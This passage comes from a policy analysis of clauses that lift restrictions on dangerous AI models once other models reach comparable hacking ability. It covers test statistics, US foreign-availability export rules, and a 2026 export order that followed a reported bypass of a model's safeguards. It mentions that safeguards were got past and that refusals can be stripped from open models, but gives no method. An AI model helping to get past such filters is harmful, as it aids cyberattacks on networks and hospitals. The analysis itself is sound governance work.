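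All these figures describe past gaps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2's score of 51 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Someone who has restricted a model at 60 wants to know when an open model will reach 60, and nobody can measure that until it happens. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that the gap for Chinese models could widen to nine months, partly because of tighter access to chips and better defences against distillation. That is a forecast, but it is a reason not to simply extend the past figures.

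A lag in months can also shrink without the models getting any closer in ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised that to every 4.7 months. An open model that can handle tasks half as long as the leading models can is 8 months behind at the slower pace, but only 4.7 months behind at the faster one. Estimates of how long defenders have should use months, but a test of parity should compare abilities.

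### How the set-up can decide the verdict

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that gives it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Suppose a restricted model scores 60 per cent on a test with a standard harness used for every developer's models, and 90 per cent with a harness that uses memory-management features from the model's developer.

If a clause required a comparator to reach 90 per cent of the restricted model's score, the threshold would be 54 per cent using the first result (60 per cent) and 81 per cent using the second (90 per cent). The choice of software would therefore determine whether a comparator that scored 70 per cent ended the restriction. The comparator might also score higher with a harness of its own, but someone would have to build one to find out by how much.

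The amount of computing a model may use during a test can also change the result. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take human experts. For GPT-5.3 Codex, that length was 3.1 hours. It rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran the model's failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). They estimated that this measure had been doubling every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. At that rate, the gain from the higher limit was equivalent to about ten months of progress, more than the 5.7 months by which the open-weight GLM-5 lagged. Some of the gain may have come from the second attempt, but unequal limits could still hide the whole lag or double it.

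Smaller testing choices also affect scores. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open models, and says its results probably underestimate these models slightly.

Testers should give a team the same time and money to get the most out of each model, then compare the best results. The standard comparison, which uses the same harness, prompt and budget for both models, is a sensible default, but a harness designed for one model can handicap another, and criminals would not limit themselves to a standard harness. If a model's weights are open, the team should also be allowed to retrain it, since anyone who downloads it can do that. Testers should publish the standard comparison as well, so that readers can see how much the verdict depends on the extra work.

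### What ten runs can and cannot show

Models don't do the same thing every time, so a tester has to run them repeatedly. On AISI's simulated network in May 2026, one model finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs and another in 3 of 10. With only ten runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Newcombe's method, which works for small samples, first finds such a range for each model's own success rate. For 6 of 10 the range is 31 to 83 per cent, and for 3 of 10 it is 11 to 60 per cent. It then combines the distances between the observed rates and the ends of these ranges:

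> lower end = 30 − √((60 − 31)² + (60 − 30)²) ≈ −12
>
> upper end = 30 + √((83 − 60)² + (30 − 11)²) ≈ +60

The better-scoring model could therefore be 60 points ahead or 12 points behind, so the data establish neither a gap nor parity. Reading "no statistically significant difference" as "comparable" would be a serious mistake, because the easiest way to get that result is to run very few tests.

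Ten runs per model can reveal a very large gap in completion rates, but they can't establish parity. Kimi K3 finished the same network once in ten runs, while the best closed model finished it seven times, which gives a confidence interval of 17 to 81 points for the gap. Even if both models finished all ten runs, the interval would extend 28 points in each direction from zero.

Results close to the threshold need the same caution. In November 2026 the testing company Vals tested models on carrying out multi-step attacks on simulated company networks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reported that an open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of tasks on average, while Daybreak, an OpenAI cyber model limited to trusted partners, completed 81 per cent. The invented clause for Model R at the start required 90 per cent as many tasks as the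 restricted model, which here is 72.9 per cent. DeepSeek would have passed by a tenth of a percentage point, and a rerun could easily have reversed the result.

### Testing for "not much worse"

Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as the standard one, and the test works just as well for models. Before testing, someone fixes a margin, the largest shortfall that would still count as comparable. The comparator passes only if the whole confidence interval for the restricted model's lead lies below the margin.

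With a margin of 10 percentage points, the results might be:

| Runs per model | Restricted model | Comparator | Interval for the restricted model's lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 30% | −12 to +60 | Not shown |
| 400 | 60% | 58% | −5 to +9 | Comparable |
| 400 | 60% | 55% | −2 to +12 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 60% | 55% | +2 to +8 | Comparable |

In the last case, the comparator is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin. In the third case, an ordinary significance test would show no significant difference between the models, but the comparator fails because it might be 12 points worse.

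The test keeps the restriction in place when there is little evidence. This gives people who want the restriction to end a reason to pay for more test runs, whereas a rule based on "no significant difference" would give them a reason to want fewer. An opponent of the restriction could object that the test is unfair to the users who are shut out, because slow testing can keep them shut out even if the models are comparable. The objection has some force, but the remedy is to require enough testing by a deadline, since a small sample is no evidence that a release is safe.

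If two models each finish half their runs, a tester needs about 390 runs of each for an 80 per cent chance of passing at a 10-point margin. A 5-point margin would require four times as many. At the prices AISI reported, 400 runs on the network would cost about $34,000 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $18,000 with GLM-5.2, which a government could afford. But 400 runs on one network would show only that the models are equally good at attacking that network. Building dozens of different networks would take experts far longer than running the models.

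### What a score leaves out

A test that limits the tokens used per task leaves out price, which a limit on spending would take into account. A run of 100 million tokens cost AISI's testers roughly $85 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 at the price of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If each run had a 5 per cent chance of success and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 97 per cent. Defenders of a network would probably notice the attacks long before the seventy-first, so the price difference matters most for attackers who try many weak targets.

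Hardware limits who can run an open model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A criminal can rent a suitable machine, but that costs money and may leave traces. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. So an ability may first appear in an open model that needs a data centre, and reach private computers months later.

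Short tasks can also conceal differences in reliability. Suppose one model completes each step of an attack 99 per cent of the time and another 97 per cent. They look almost identical on a test of single steps, but over 32 consecutive steps the first succeeds 72 per cent of the time and the second 38 per cent. This may partly explain why GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and nearly seven on its networks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, however, because it has fewer networks than tasks.

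CAISI and AISI test closed models with their filters off to measure their maximum capabilities, but the public gets these models with the filters on. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, yet it never refused to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, and anyone who hosts it can remove its remaining refusals. An open model that scores somewhat below a closed one may therefore already be more useful to a criminal. Whoever applies a clause needs the scores without safeguards, in case someone gets past the filters. They also need to compare the restricted model as its developer would sell it with the open model after its refusals are removed.

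Finally, developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps partly because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but a week later AISI and CAISI found it well behind the strongest models at hacking. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported that Z.ai similarly claimed in August that GLM-5.3 had outperformed Mythos 5 on one cyber benchmark.

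A gap between a model's public and private test scores doesn't prove that its developer trained it for the public test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and 44 per cent on the unpublished PortBench. That drop looks suspicious next to GPT-5.5's scores of 81 and 78, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, scored 73 and 41, almost the same as DeepSeek. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Either way, a clause should use unpublished tasks to compare models.

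### A usable parity test

The invented clause for Model R relied on an unpublished test by a National Testing Institute. A specification for that test might read:

> The test has two parts: building working attacks on real software, and attacking a simulated company network from start to finish. The comparator must pass both, and only completed attacks count. It passes a part if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for Model R's lead lies below 10 percentage points. The Institute may not change this margin after testing has begun. Both models get the same tools and the same spending limit per attempt, and separate teams with equal time and money adapt the prompts and harness to each model. The Institute tests Model R without its filters and the comparator without its refusals. Each model makes at least 400 attempts at each part, spread over at least 50 unpublished tasks. The confidence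 interval must allow for the fact that attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. A pass takes effect only if a second test, with new tasks, gives the same result. The Institute retests the strongest comparator every three months.

These conditions replace the original clause's single figure of 90 per cent. Because there are two parts, a comparator that solves puzzles but fails at real attacks can't pass. The ten-point margin is arbitrary, and a restriction on attacks against hospitals might need a smaller one. If Model R completes only 8 per cent of attacks, a comparator that completes none could pass, so the Institute should choose tasks that Model R completes roughly half the time.

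The condition about related attempts can make the test much more demanding. If a model gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, eight attempts at that task provide no more information than one, and 400 attempts spread evenly over 50 tasks provide only as much as 50 attempts. Comparing the two models task by task recovers some of the lost precision, but the Institute might still need several hundred different tasks for a 10-point margin.

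The second test makes it less likely that a lucky pass will end the restriction. A comparator whose true shortfall is exactly 10 points has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing any one test. If the Institute tested 20 such models, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40 per cent, and one is enough to end the restriction. Requiring a second pass on new tasks cuts that chance to about 1 per cent.

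Models need regular retesting even if nobody releases a new one, because people keep finding better ways to use existing models. A comparator that fails in March may pass in June with the same weights and a better harness.

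## Who decides that parity has been reached

One body can run the parity test while another decides whether to accept the result and end the restriction. For example, a government institute might find two models equally good at attacking networks, and a minister might still refuse to lift the restriction on one of them. The existing clauses mostly leave it to the developer to judge whether parity has been reached, and a regulator or the public can object later if they find out.

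American export officials have been making this kind of decision since the 1980s. They make a finding of "foreign availability" when buyers can get a comparable product from foreign sources, so that controlling the American one achieves little.

### How a foreign-availability decision works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, Part 768 of the US export regulations, covers products that the government controls for reasons of national security. A decision goes through these steps:

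1. **Petition.** Anyone may ask the Bureau at any time to remove the licence requirement for a product. An exporter whose licence application has failed has 90 days to ask for approval of that one sale. A Technical Advisory Committee, which advises the government on a class of products, can also certify that a product is available, and the Commerce Secretary can start an assessment unprompted.
2. **Acceptance.** The Bureau decides whether there is enough evidence to begin.
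3. **Investigation.** It collects evidence from industry, foreign governments, the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies.
4. **Decision.** The Secretary decides within four months of the start for a private petition, and the result must go for publication within five. The limit for a committee's certification is 90 days. Assessments that the Secretary starts have no deadline.
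5. **Release or override.** If the finding is positive, the licence requirement ends unless the President overrides the finding or there is a foreign policy reason to keep it.

The deadlines apply only after the Bureau accepts the evidence as sufficient, so the Bureau can take a long time to reach that decision without missing a deadline.

To qualify, a product must come from a non-US source, be "available-in-fact" to the country in question, be of comparable quality, and exist in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

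Comparable quality covers function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. The last criterion is the most useful for AI because it favours tests in the restricted domain over a general index. Technological approach matters much less, since an attacker doesn't care how a developer trained the model.

For a country the regulation treats as an adversary, sufficient quantity means enough to meet its military needs, so a few prototypes of a foreign machine tool would not count. An open-weight model passes this test almost automatically because anyone can copy it, although running it still requires the hardware. A closed model that its developer can serve to only a few hundred customers might fail.

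The availability test accounts for restricted access, which most AI clauses do not address. A foreign product ordinarily doesn't count as available to a friendly country if buyers there can get it only under a licence from a government that cooperates with US controls. By the same reasoning, a rival's model that only vetted defenders can use should not end a restriction.

Export law requires a non-US source because the US government can control American suppliers itself, so only foreign ones can defeat its controls. A company that restricts its own model has no control over any other developer, American or foreign, so the equivalent requirement for a company is a comparable model from any other developer, as in the clause for Model R.

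Petitioners can submit catalogues, sales receipts, photographs, eyewitness reports, samples and comparisons by independent laboratories. Much of this evidence helps prove that a product exists and is on sale, which is usually obvious for an AI model. A developer's catalogue is no better evidence of quality than its own benchmark scores.

The President can override a positive finding if ending the control would harm national security. An override lasts six months, and the President can extend it by up to 12 months if negotiations to remove the foreign supply are making progress. For overrides of most findings, the Bureau must publish a short explanation and an estimate of the economic cost. If the negotiations fail, the control ends. Negotiations could hardly remove an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, so an override would in practice give defenders an extra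 6 to 18 months.

Parts of the regulation look neglected. Its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004, and it still describes consultations with COCOM, the Cold War body through which the US and its allies coordinated their export controls. It cites the Export Administration Act of 1979 as its authority, although Congress replaced most of that Act in 2018.

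### The record in the 1980s

In 1977, Congress first directed the government not to control exports of goods that the Soviet bloc could freely get elsewhere, unless the President decided that national security required controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditor, examined how the Commerce Department had carried out this policy. By July 1987, Commerce had started 35 assessments and completed nine. Two led it to end controls because of foreign availability, one on saws for cutting semiconductor wafers and the other on a type of infrared detector. In three others, Commerce decided that existing rules did not require a licence. The other four findings were negative.

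The nine completed cases took an average of 16 months and a median of 12, although the standard was 90 days. One unfinished case had been open for 47 months. The seven cases certified by advisory committees, for which the statute set the 90-day limit, had already taken 8 months on average, and three of them were still open.

Gathering evidence and writing the first draft was the slowest stage, with a median of seven months. The office had 19 staff and struggled to get confidential information about foreign companies' products. Disagreement with the Defense Department caused further delay. Commerce officials told GAO that Defense often disputed positive findings and had never opposed a negative one. The law required Commerce only to consult Defense, but GAO concluded that Commerce was reluctant to publish a finding without its agreement. Commerce had yet to finish ten cases in which Defense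 had already replied, and all ten drafts were positive. Five had only recently reached that stage, but one had been waiting for more than three years and two others for more than two.

Commerce denied being reluctant and said it was right to consider Defense's evidence fully. The departments also disagreed about how to share evidence. Commerce invited Defense to read its files at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff for that and wanted photocopies.

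Delays continued even after the President had made a decision. In June 1987 the White House told Commerce that he had declined to override its findings on three products, including machines called jig grinders, but Commerce did not publish the jig grinder finding until December. GAO's *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987), testimony to Congress in March of that year, found that the 1985 amendments had not shortened the list of controlled products as Congress intended. The programme produced more positive findings later in 1987, so GAO's figures describe only its early years.

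A median of 12 months would be far too slow for AI. If a comparator appeared six months after the restricted model and the finding took another year, the restriction would last 18 months, and both developers would probably have replaced their models several times by then. But a model is much easier to examine than a foreign factory. The British and American testing institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 about a week after Moonshot released its own scores. The second problem is the most likely to carry over to AI. An agency that would be blamed for a mistaken release can delay any finding it dislikes.

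Controls can also continue when everyone agrees that the product is easy to get elsewhere. GAO (1987) noted in a later update that Commerce's January 1989 report candidly discussed the wide foreign availability of almost all items controlled for foreign policy reasons. Part 768 doesn't cover those controls, and some may have served a different purpose. For example, a government that refuses to sell police equipment to a dictator may not want to be the supplier.

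### The encryption exception

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption products from the list of controlled munitions to the Commerce Department's list, where the foreign-availability rules would normally have applied. *Executive Order 13026* (govinfo) exempted them from those rules. In it, Clinton determined that exporting encryption could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that the government could not expose questions about foreign availability to public disclosure or judicial review without revealing classified information. A further clause, in the legal archive IPMall's copy of the order, allowed the Commerce Secretary to consider comparable foreign products at his discretion. Part 768 of the export regulations still contains the exemption.

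There was a reasonable argument for secrecy. If American intelligence could read messages protected by a foreign product that looked as strong as an American one, a public finding that the two were not comparable would have warned the foreign product's users to switch. But the same secrecy would have protected a government that had no such advantage and wanted to keep the controls anyway, and outsiders could not tell which was true.

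People who wanted to export encryption went to court on other grounds. In one case, a programmer challenged the decision that he needed a licence to export a diskette of encryption software. In a brief to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government argued that courts could not review such decisions because they involved policy judgements reserved for the executive. Another court had already found the earlier licensing scheme for encryption software to be an unlawful prior restraint on speech, according to its August 1997 ruling, available from the digital rights group EFF (1997). That court was deciding whether the government could require a licence at all, so it did not need to compare American and foreign products.

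The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the controls then loosened in stages. In 1996 the government eased them for products with key recovery, which lets a third party recover the key to a user's messages, and for products going to financial institutions. In 1998 it relaxed the rules for 56-bit encryption and for stronger products sold to certain customers, such as insurers and foreign subsidiaries of American companies. In September 1999 it announced that, after a technical review, exporters could sell encryption of any strength to most users outside countries it considered terrorist.

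Each stage depended on the product's features or the type of customer, not on a formal finding about foreign products. Foreign competition was still one of the main arguments against the controls, and it probably had some influence. But officials could decide how much weight to give it, and exporters could not force a decision by proving that a comparable foreign product existed. Under an AI clause with a similar exception, parity would end the restrictions only if the government chose to let it.

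### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Nobody had agreed on a test for parity or on who would judge it when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its public release, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an order requiring a licence to provide Fable or Mythos models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The order, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), applied "until further notice". Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

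*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identified two legal grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about products that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The firm considered it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide restriction, and novel to treat access over the internet as an export. The AI Diffusion Rule had restricted only model weights.

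Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the technique revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reported this as a claim that other public models had similar workarounds, which is a different argument. Similar workarounds in other models might mean that the whole industry had a problem, but if those models could find the same flaws without a bypass, the hole in Fable 5's safeguards gave attackers nothing new.

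Anthropic supported its claim with tests, which it described on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. All eight models Anthropic tested could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

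Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave a more alarming account. It reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. If so, Anthropic's comparison would not have settled the matter, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The dispute was therefore mainly about how much the technique unlocked. The examples in the Amazon report show only the least it could do, so a determined attacker might have got more from it even though weaker models could match those examples. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and allowed only routine defensive work.

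Part 768 would have been little help to Anthropic even if it had applied to an order of this kind. Of the models Anthropic named, only Kimi K2.7 came from a foreign source. The regulation also requires a comparison of whole products, and reproducing one demonstration did not make Kimi K2.7 comparable to Mythos 5. The Secretary would also have had four months to decide, but the controls lasted 18 days.

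The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reported that Anthropic's negotiations with the government in mid-June included its testing centre, CAISI, and the office of the National Cyber Director. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In his letter, he listed three commitments by Anthropic, which were to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for model releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique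 in more than 99 per cent of cases.

The stated grounds did not include parity. Officials may have privately accepted that other models could do the same things, and found it easier to announce new commitments than to admit a mistake. Or they may have rejected the argument and relied on the new filter. Anthropic reported that CAISI found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but that judgement was not about other models. The episode therefore set no precedent on what counts as comparable. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change, but did not define criteria or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

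### Anthropic's own parity rule

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published details of its filters, which include a small parity trigger. The filters are meant to stop the model from finding software flaws that "other widely available models" cannot easily find. Anthropic puts flaws that other models or tools can already find in a lower-risk category. It expects to allow many requests in that category, though for now it still blocks a large share as a precaution. As other models improve, more of the flaws Fable 5 can find should move into the lower-risk category.

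Anthropic decides when other models have reached parity. It hasn't specified how many of them must be able to find a flaw, how often they must succeed, or whether it will announce a change. This arrangement is tolerable for a filter, because Anthropic can tighten it again within hours and its staff know better than anyone what the model can do, but it would be a poor one for decisions that are harder to reverse.

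Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around its safeguards also uses a baseline that changes over time. One score measures how much a technique adds to the tools attackers already have, and if that score is zero, the overall rating is zero. In Anthropic's example, someone uses a technique to make a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The technique would rate as serious in December 2021, when in the example no other tool could find the flaw, but as zero today, because every scanner detects it. Anthropic allows reviewers to raise a rating above the calculated level but not to lower it, which protects well against wishful thinking as long as someone checks the score that can reduce the rating to zero.

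### AISLE and the Mythos findings

A parity claim can depend heavily on what the testers gave the models, as a dispute about Mythos Preview shows. In April 2026 AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, reported that small open models had recovered findings credited to Mythos Preview. AISLE had isolated the relevant code and shown it to the models. One objection is that Mythos Preview's achievement was finding the flaws in large programs, and recognising a flaw is much easier once someone has pointed to the right place.

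False alarms make the difference clearer. Imagine a program with 10,000 functions (short, self-contained pieces of code), one of which has a serious flaw. Two models each recognise the flaw 90 per cent of the time when shown that function. One of them also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound functions, and the other on 0.1 per cent:

| | Success when shown the flawed function | False alarms across the whole program | Expert time to check them, at 30 minutes each |
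|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 90% | About 500 | About 250 hours |
| Restricted model | 90% | About 10 | About 5 hours |

The models look identical in a test that uses only the flawed function. In real use, one saves an expert a lot of work, while the other may create more work than it saves.

The objection doesn't refute AISLE's argument. A small model is cheap enough to run on every function in a program, and other software could filter out most of its false alarms by trying to trigger each suspected flaw. If such a system worked well, it would be useful to attackers even if the small model was weak on its own. A judge could settle this by giving each team whole programs it had never seen, some containing a flaw and some with that flaw repaired, and comparing the real flaws found, the false alarms and the total cost. The ability to build a working attack from a flaw would need a separate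 test.

Part of the same objection applies to Anthropic's June tests, because its staff already knew which flaws to look for. But the technique reportedly involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, so a comparison using the same code was closer to what an attacker would have done. Still, the flaws were already public, so models might have learned about them in training.

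AISLE and Anthropic also had commercial reasons to welcome their own results. AISLE sells a system for finding flaws, so it benefits if the underlying model hardly matters. Anthropic benefited when Mythos Preview looked exceptional in April and when the abilities exposed in Fable 5 looked ordinary in June. Both of Anthropic's claims may be true, but neither company should decide whether parity has been reached.

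### Seven possible judges

These ratings are rough, and the speeds assume that the judge already has the staff and the models it needs:

| Judge | Access to the models | Expertise | Speed | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted developer | Full for its own model, limited for closed rivals | High | Days | Wants parity found if the restriction costs it sales |
| Rival developer | Full for its own model, little or none for the restricted one | High | Days | May want to advertise parity, or to keep a competitor restricted |
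| Government testing institute | Good if developers cooperate | High | Weeks | Depends on the government that funds it |
| Licensing agency | Can require information from applicants | High in export law, lower in AI testing | Months | More likely to be blamed for a bad release than for delay |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever developers allow | High | Weeks | May depend on developers for access or income |
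| Expert panel | Relies on others' tests | Broad | Weeks or months | Members may work for affected companies |
| Court | Relies on the parties' evidence | High in law, low in AI testing | Months or years | Usually none |

When a government imposes the restriction, as in June, the developer gains from a finding of parity. But a developer that restricts a model voluntarily and charges vetted customers a high price for it may prefer to keep claiming that no other model is comparable.

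Rivals can provide useful evidence of parity, but they are unsuitable to decide whether it has been reached. In June, for example, Amazon had reasons both to protect Fable 5 and to damage it, because it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also develops its own. Its researchers' report may have been honest, but someone else still needed to check it.

A government testing institute seems the best body to establish the facts. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested closed models without their filters, which few outsiders can do. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls, and the public learned CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic. A parity clause should require the institute to publish its own findings, so that neither the department nor the developer can choose which ones the public sees.

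The licensing agency can legally end an export control, but it would probably need the institute's help. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reported that the part of the Bureau that administers export controls had 218 positions, one more than at the start of the period GAO examined, while the enforcement side had gained 76. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) recommended better workforce planning and information sharing, and Commerce agreed. GAO had also found problems with information sharing in 1988. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic critic of the administration, cited reports that the Bureau had stopped issuing timely licences.

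Independent evaluators have more freedom to publish but less access. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the problem they face with Fable 5. If they test it without its filters, their score applies to a model the public can't use, and if they leave the filters on, Anthropic can change the result at any time by adjusting them. An evaluator would need a fixed version of the model throughout the test, and a contract that stops the developer from withdrawing access because it dislikes the early results.

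A panel is better at questions of judgement, such as whether a ten-point shortfall matters when the targets are hospitals. The Technical Advisory Committees are a precedent, although in the 1980s Commerce still had to do its own investigation after one of them issued a certification. Panel members with relevant experience will often have worked for one of the companies, so the rules should require them to disclose this and withdraw from cases where it matters.

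Courts are poorly suited to testing whether models are comparable, but they can make those who decide follow their own rules. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over the June order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. A full trial could hardly have finished in the 18 days before Commerce withdrew the controls. For short restrictions, the threat of review may matter more than the review itself, because officials who expect to explain a decision in court have a reason to write down their evidence.

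### Rules for whoever decides

Requesting a test should require less evidence than ending the restriction. A small security firm that has been refused access to Model R can't run the comparison itself, so it should only have to provide credible evidence that the comparator is strong, as a petitioner does under Part 768. The testing institute should then do the comparison. If the institute can't establish parity after enough testing, the restriction should stay.

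Deciding what should happen if the judge never answers is harder. In 1987 the House and the Senate passed bills that removed the licence requirement if Commerce missed its deadline, set at 180 days in one bill and 120 in the other. The Defense Department worried that strategic goods would be released without proper analysis. Part 768 now has deadlines but specifies no consequence for missing them.

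If a restriction ends when the judge doesn't rule in time, the judge can't block a finding by delaying it, but petitioners can try to overload the judge. Suppose the judge is an institute that can complete eight tests a year and receives 12 petitions. Four restrictions would end without a test, so developers with weak cases would have a strong incentive to file early and repeatedly. If the restriction instead stays in place until the institute rules, the institute can keep a model restricted for years by doing nothing, much as Commerce left some positive drafts unpublished. Passing the decision to a second judge when the first misses the deadline avoids the worst of both problems.

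Deadlines should run from the day the petition arrives, because a judge that can choose when the clock starts can delay its decision. The judge also needs to publish its reasons, which the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 would make difficult. It should keep the test tasks secret, but it can usually publish scores, margins and test conditions.

Part 768 allows appeals against a negative finding but not a positive one, and nobody can appeal the President's override. This is reasonable in export law, where the Defense Department can object before a decision. In an AI case, a mistaken release might harm organizations such as hospitals and water companies, and they should be able to object too. Their appeal has to finish before the restriction ends, particularly if the developer intends to publish the weights.

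For Model R, a clause on procedure could read:

> Anyone may ask the Institute to test a named comparator by giving credible evidence that it may pass. The Institute must either refuse the request within 14 days and publish its reasons, or publish a finding within 90 days of receiving it. If it does neither, the decision passes to an independent evaluator named in advance, which has 45 days to decide. If the evaluator also fails to decide, the restriction continues for no more than six months, during which the Institute must complete the test or the minister must explain to Parliament why it has not. The Institute must publish scores, margins and test conditions, but not the tasks. The Developer, any excluded user and any operator of critical infrastructure may appeal on the ground that the Institute broke these rules. Any appeal must end before the 60-day delay does.

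The backup evaluator is the expensive part of the arrangement because it would need its own unpublished tasks and staff who could start at short notice. It would also need an agreement, made before anyone missed a deadline, that gave it access to an unfiltered Model R. Otherwise, a developer that wanted the restriction to continue could block the evaluation by refusing to hand over the model.

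## Whether the trigger makes developers race

A parity trigger could start a race because it makes one company's freedom to sell a model depend on another company's progress. Whether it does depends on what each party gains when the restriction ends, and the restricted developer, a closed rival, an open-weight rival and a government all want different things.

### A release game over 12 months

Suppose a developer has finished a model that a rule keeps off the public market. A closed rival is building a comparable one. It can release its model at the end of month 9, or at the end of month 5 if it rushes, perhaps by cutting its safety tests short. A sole public supplier earns 10 a month. Two suppliers earn 4 each, because they compete on price. The restricted developer earns nothing from its model until the restriction ends. These are the invented earnings over 12 months, before the cost of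 rushing:

| Rule | Rival releases | Rival earns | Restricted developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Month 5 | 28 | 78 |
| No restriction | Month 9 | 12 | 102 |
| Fixed term ending at month 9 | Month 5 | 52 | 12 |
| Fixed term ending at month 9 | Month 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Parity trigger, one month's delay | Month 5 | 34 | 24 |
| Parity trigger, one month's delay | Month 9 | 18 | 8 |

Under the fixed term, rushing gives the rival four months with the market to itself and a gain of 40 (52 with rushing, 12 without). Under the trigger, the restricted model can enter the market a month after the rival's release, so the rival has the market to itself for one month no matter when it releases. Rushing then gains the rival only 16 (34 with rushing, 18 without). If rushing cost 25 in extra staff and computing, the rival would rush under the fixed term but not under the trigger.

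The rival also gains 16 from rushing when there is no restriction, so the trigger doesn't discourage rushing compared with an ordinary market. It removes the extra gain that the fixed term creates. A shorter term, ending by month 5, would also remove it and leave the rival's gain at 16. With the trigger, a delay of up to three months after parity keeps the gain at 16, but a six-month delay raises it to 34.

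The restricted developer's position changes more. With no restriction, a faster rival costs it 24, and under the fixed term the rival's speed makes no difference to it. Under the trigger, it earns 16 more if the rival rushes (24 against 8), so it has a reason to want replication and even to help with it. The two companies together gain 32 from an early release, so if rushing cost the rival 20, the restricted developer could cover 5 of that and both would be better off. It could help with cash, or by publishing more about its methods or guarding its model less carefully against copying.

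Sales to vetted customers can reverse this. If they bring in 5 a month during the restriction, the restricted developer earns 54 when the rival rushes and 58 when it doesn't, so it prefers that the rival not rush. The break-even point is 4 a month, the same as the restricted developer's share of the public market.

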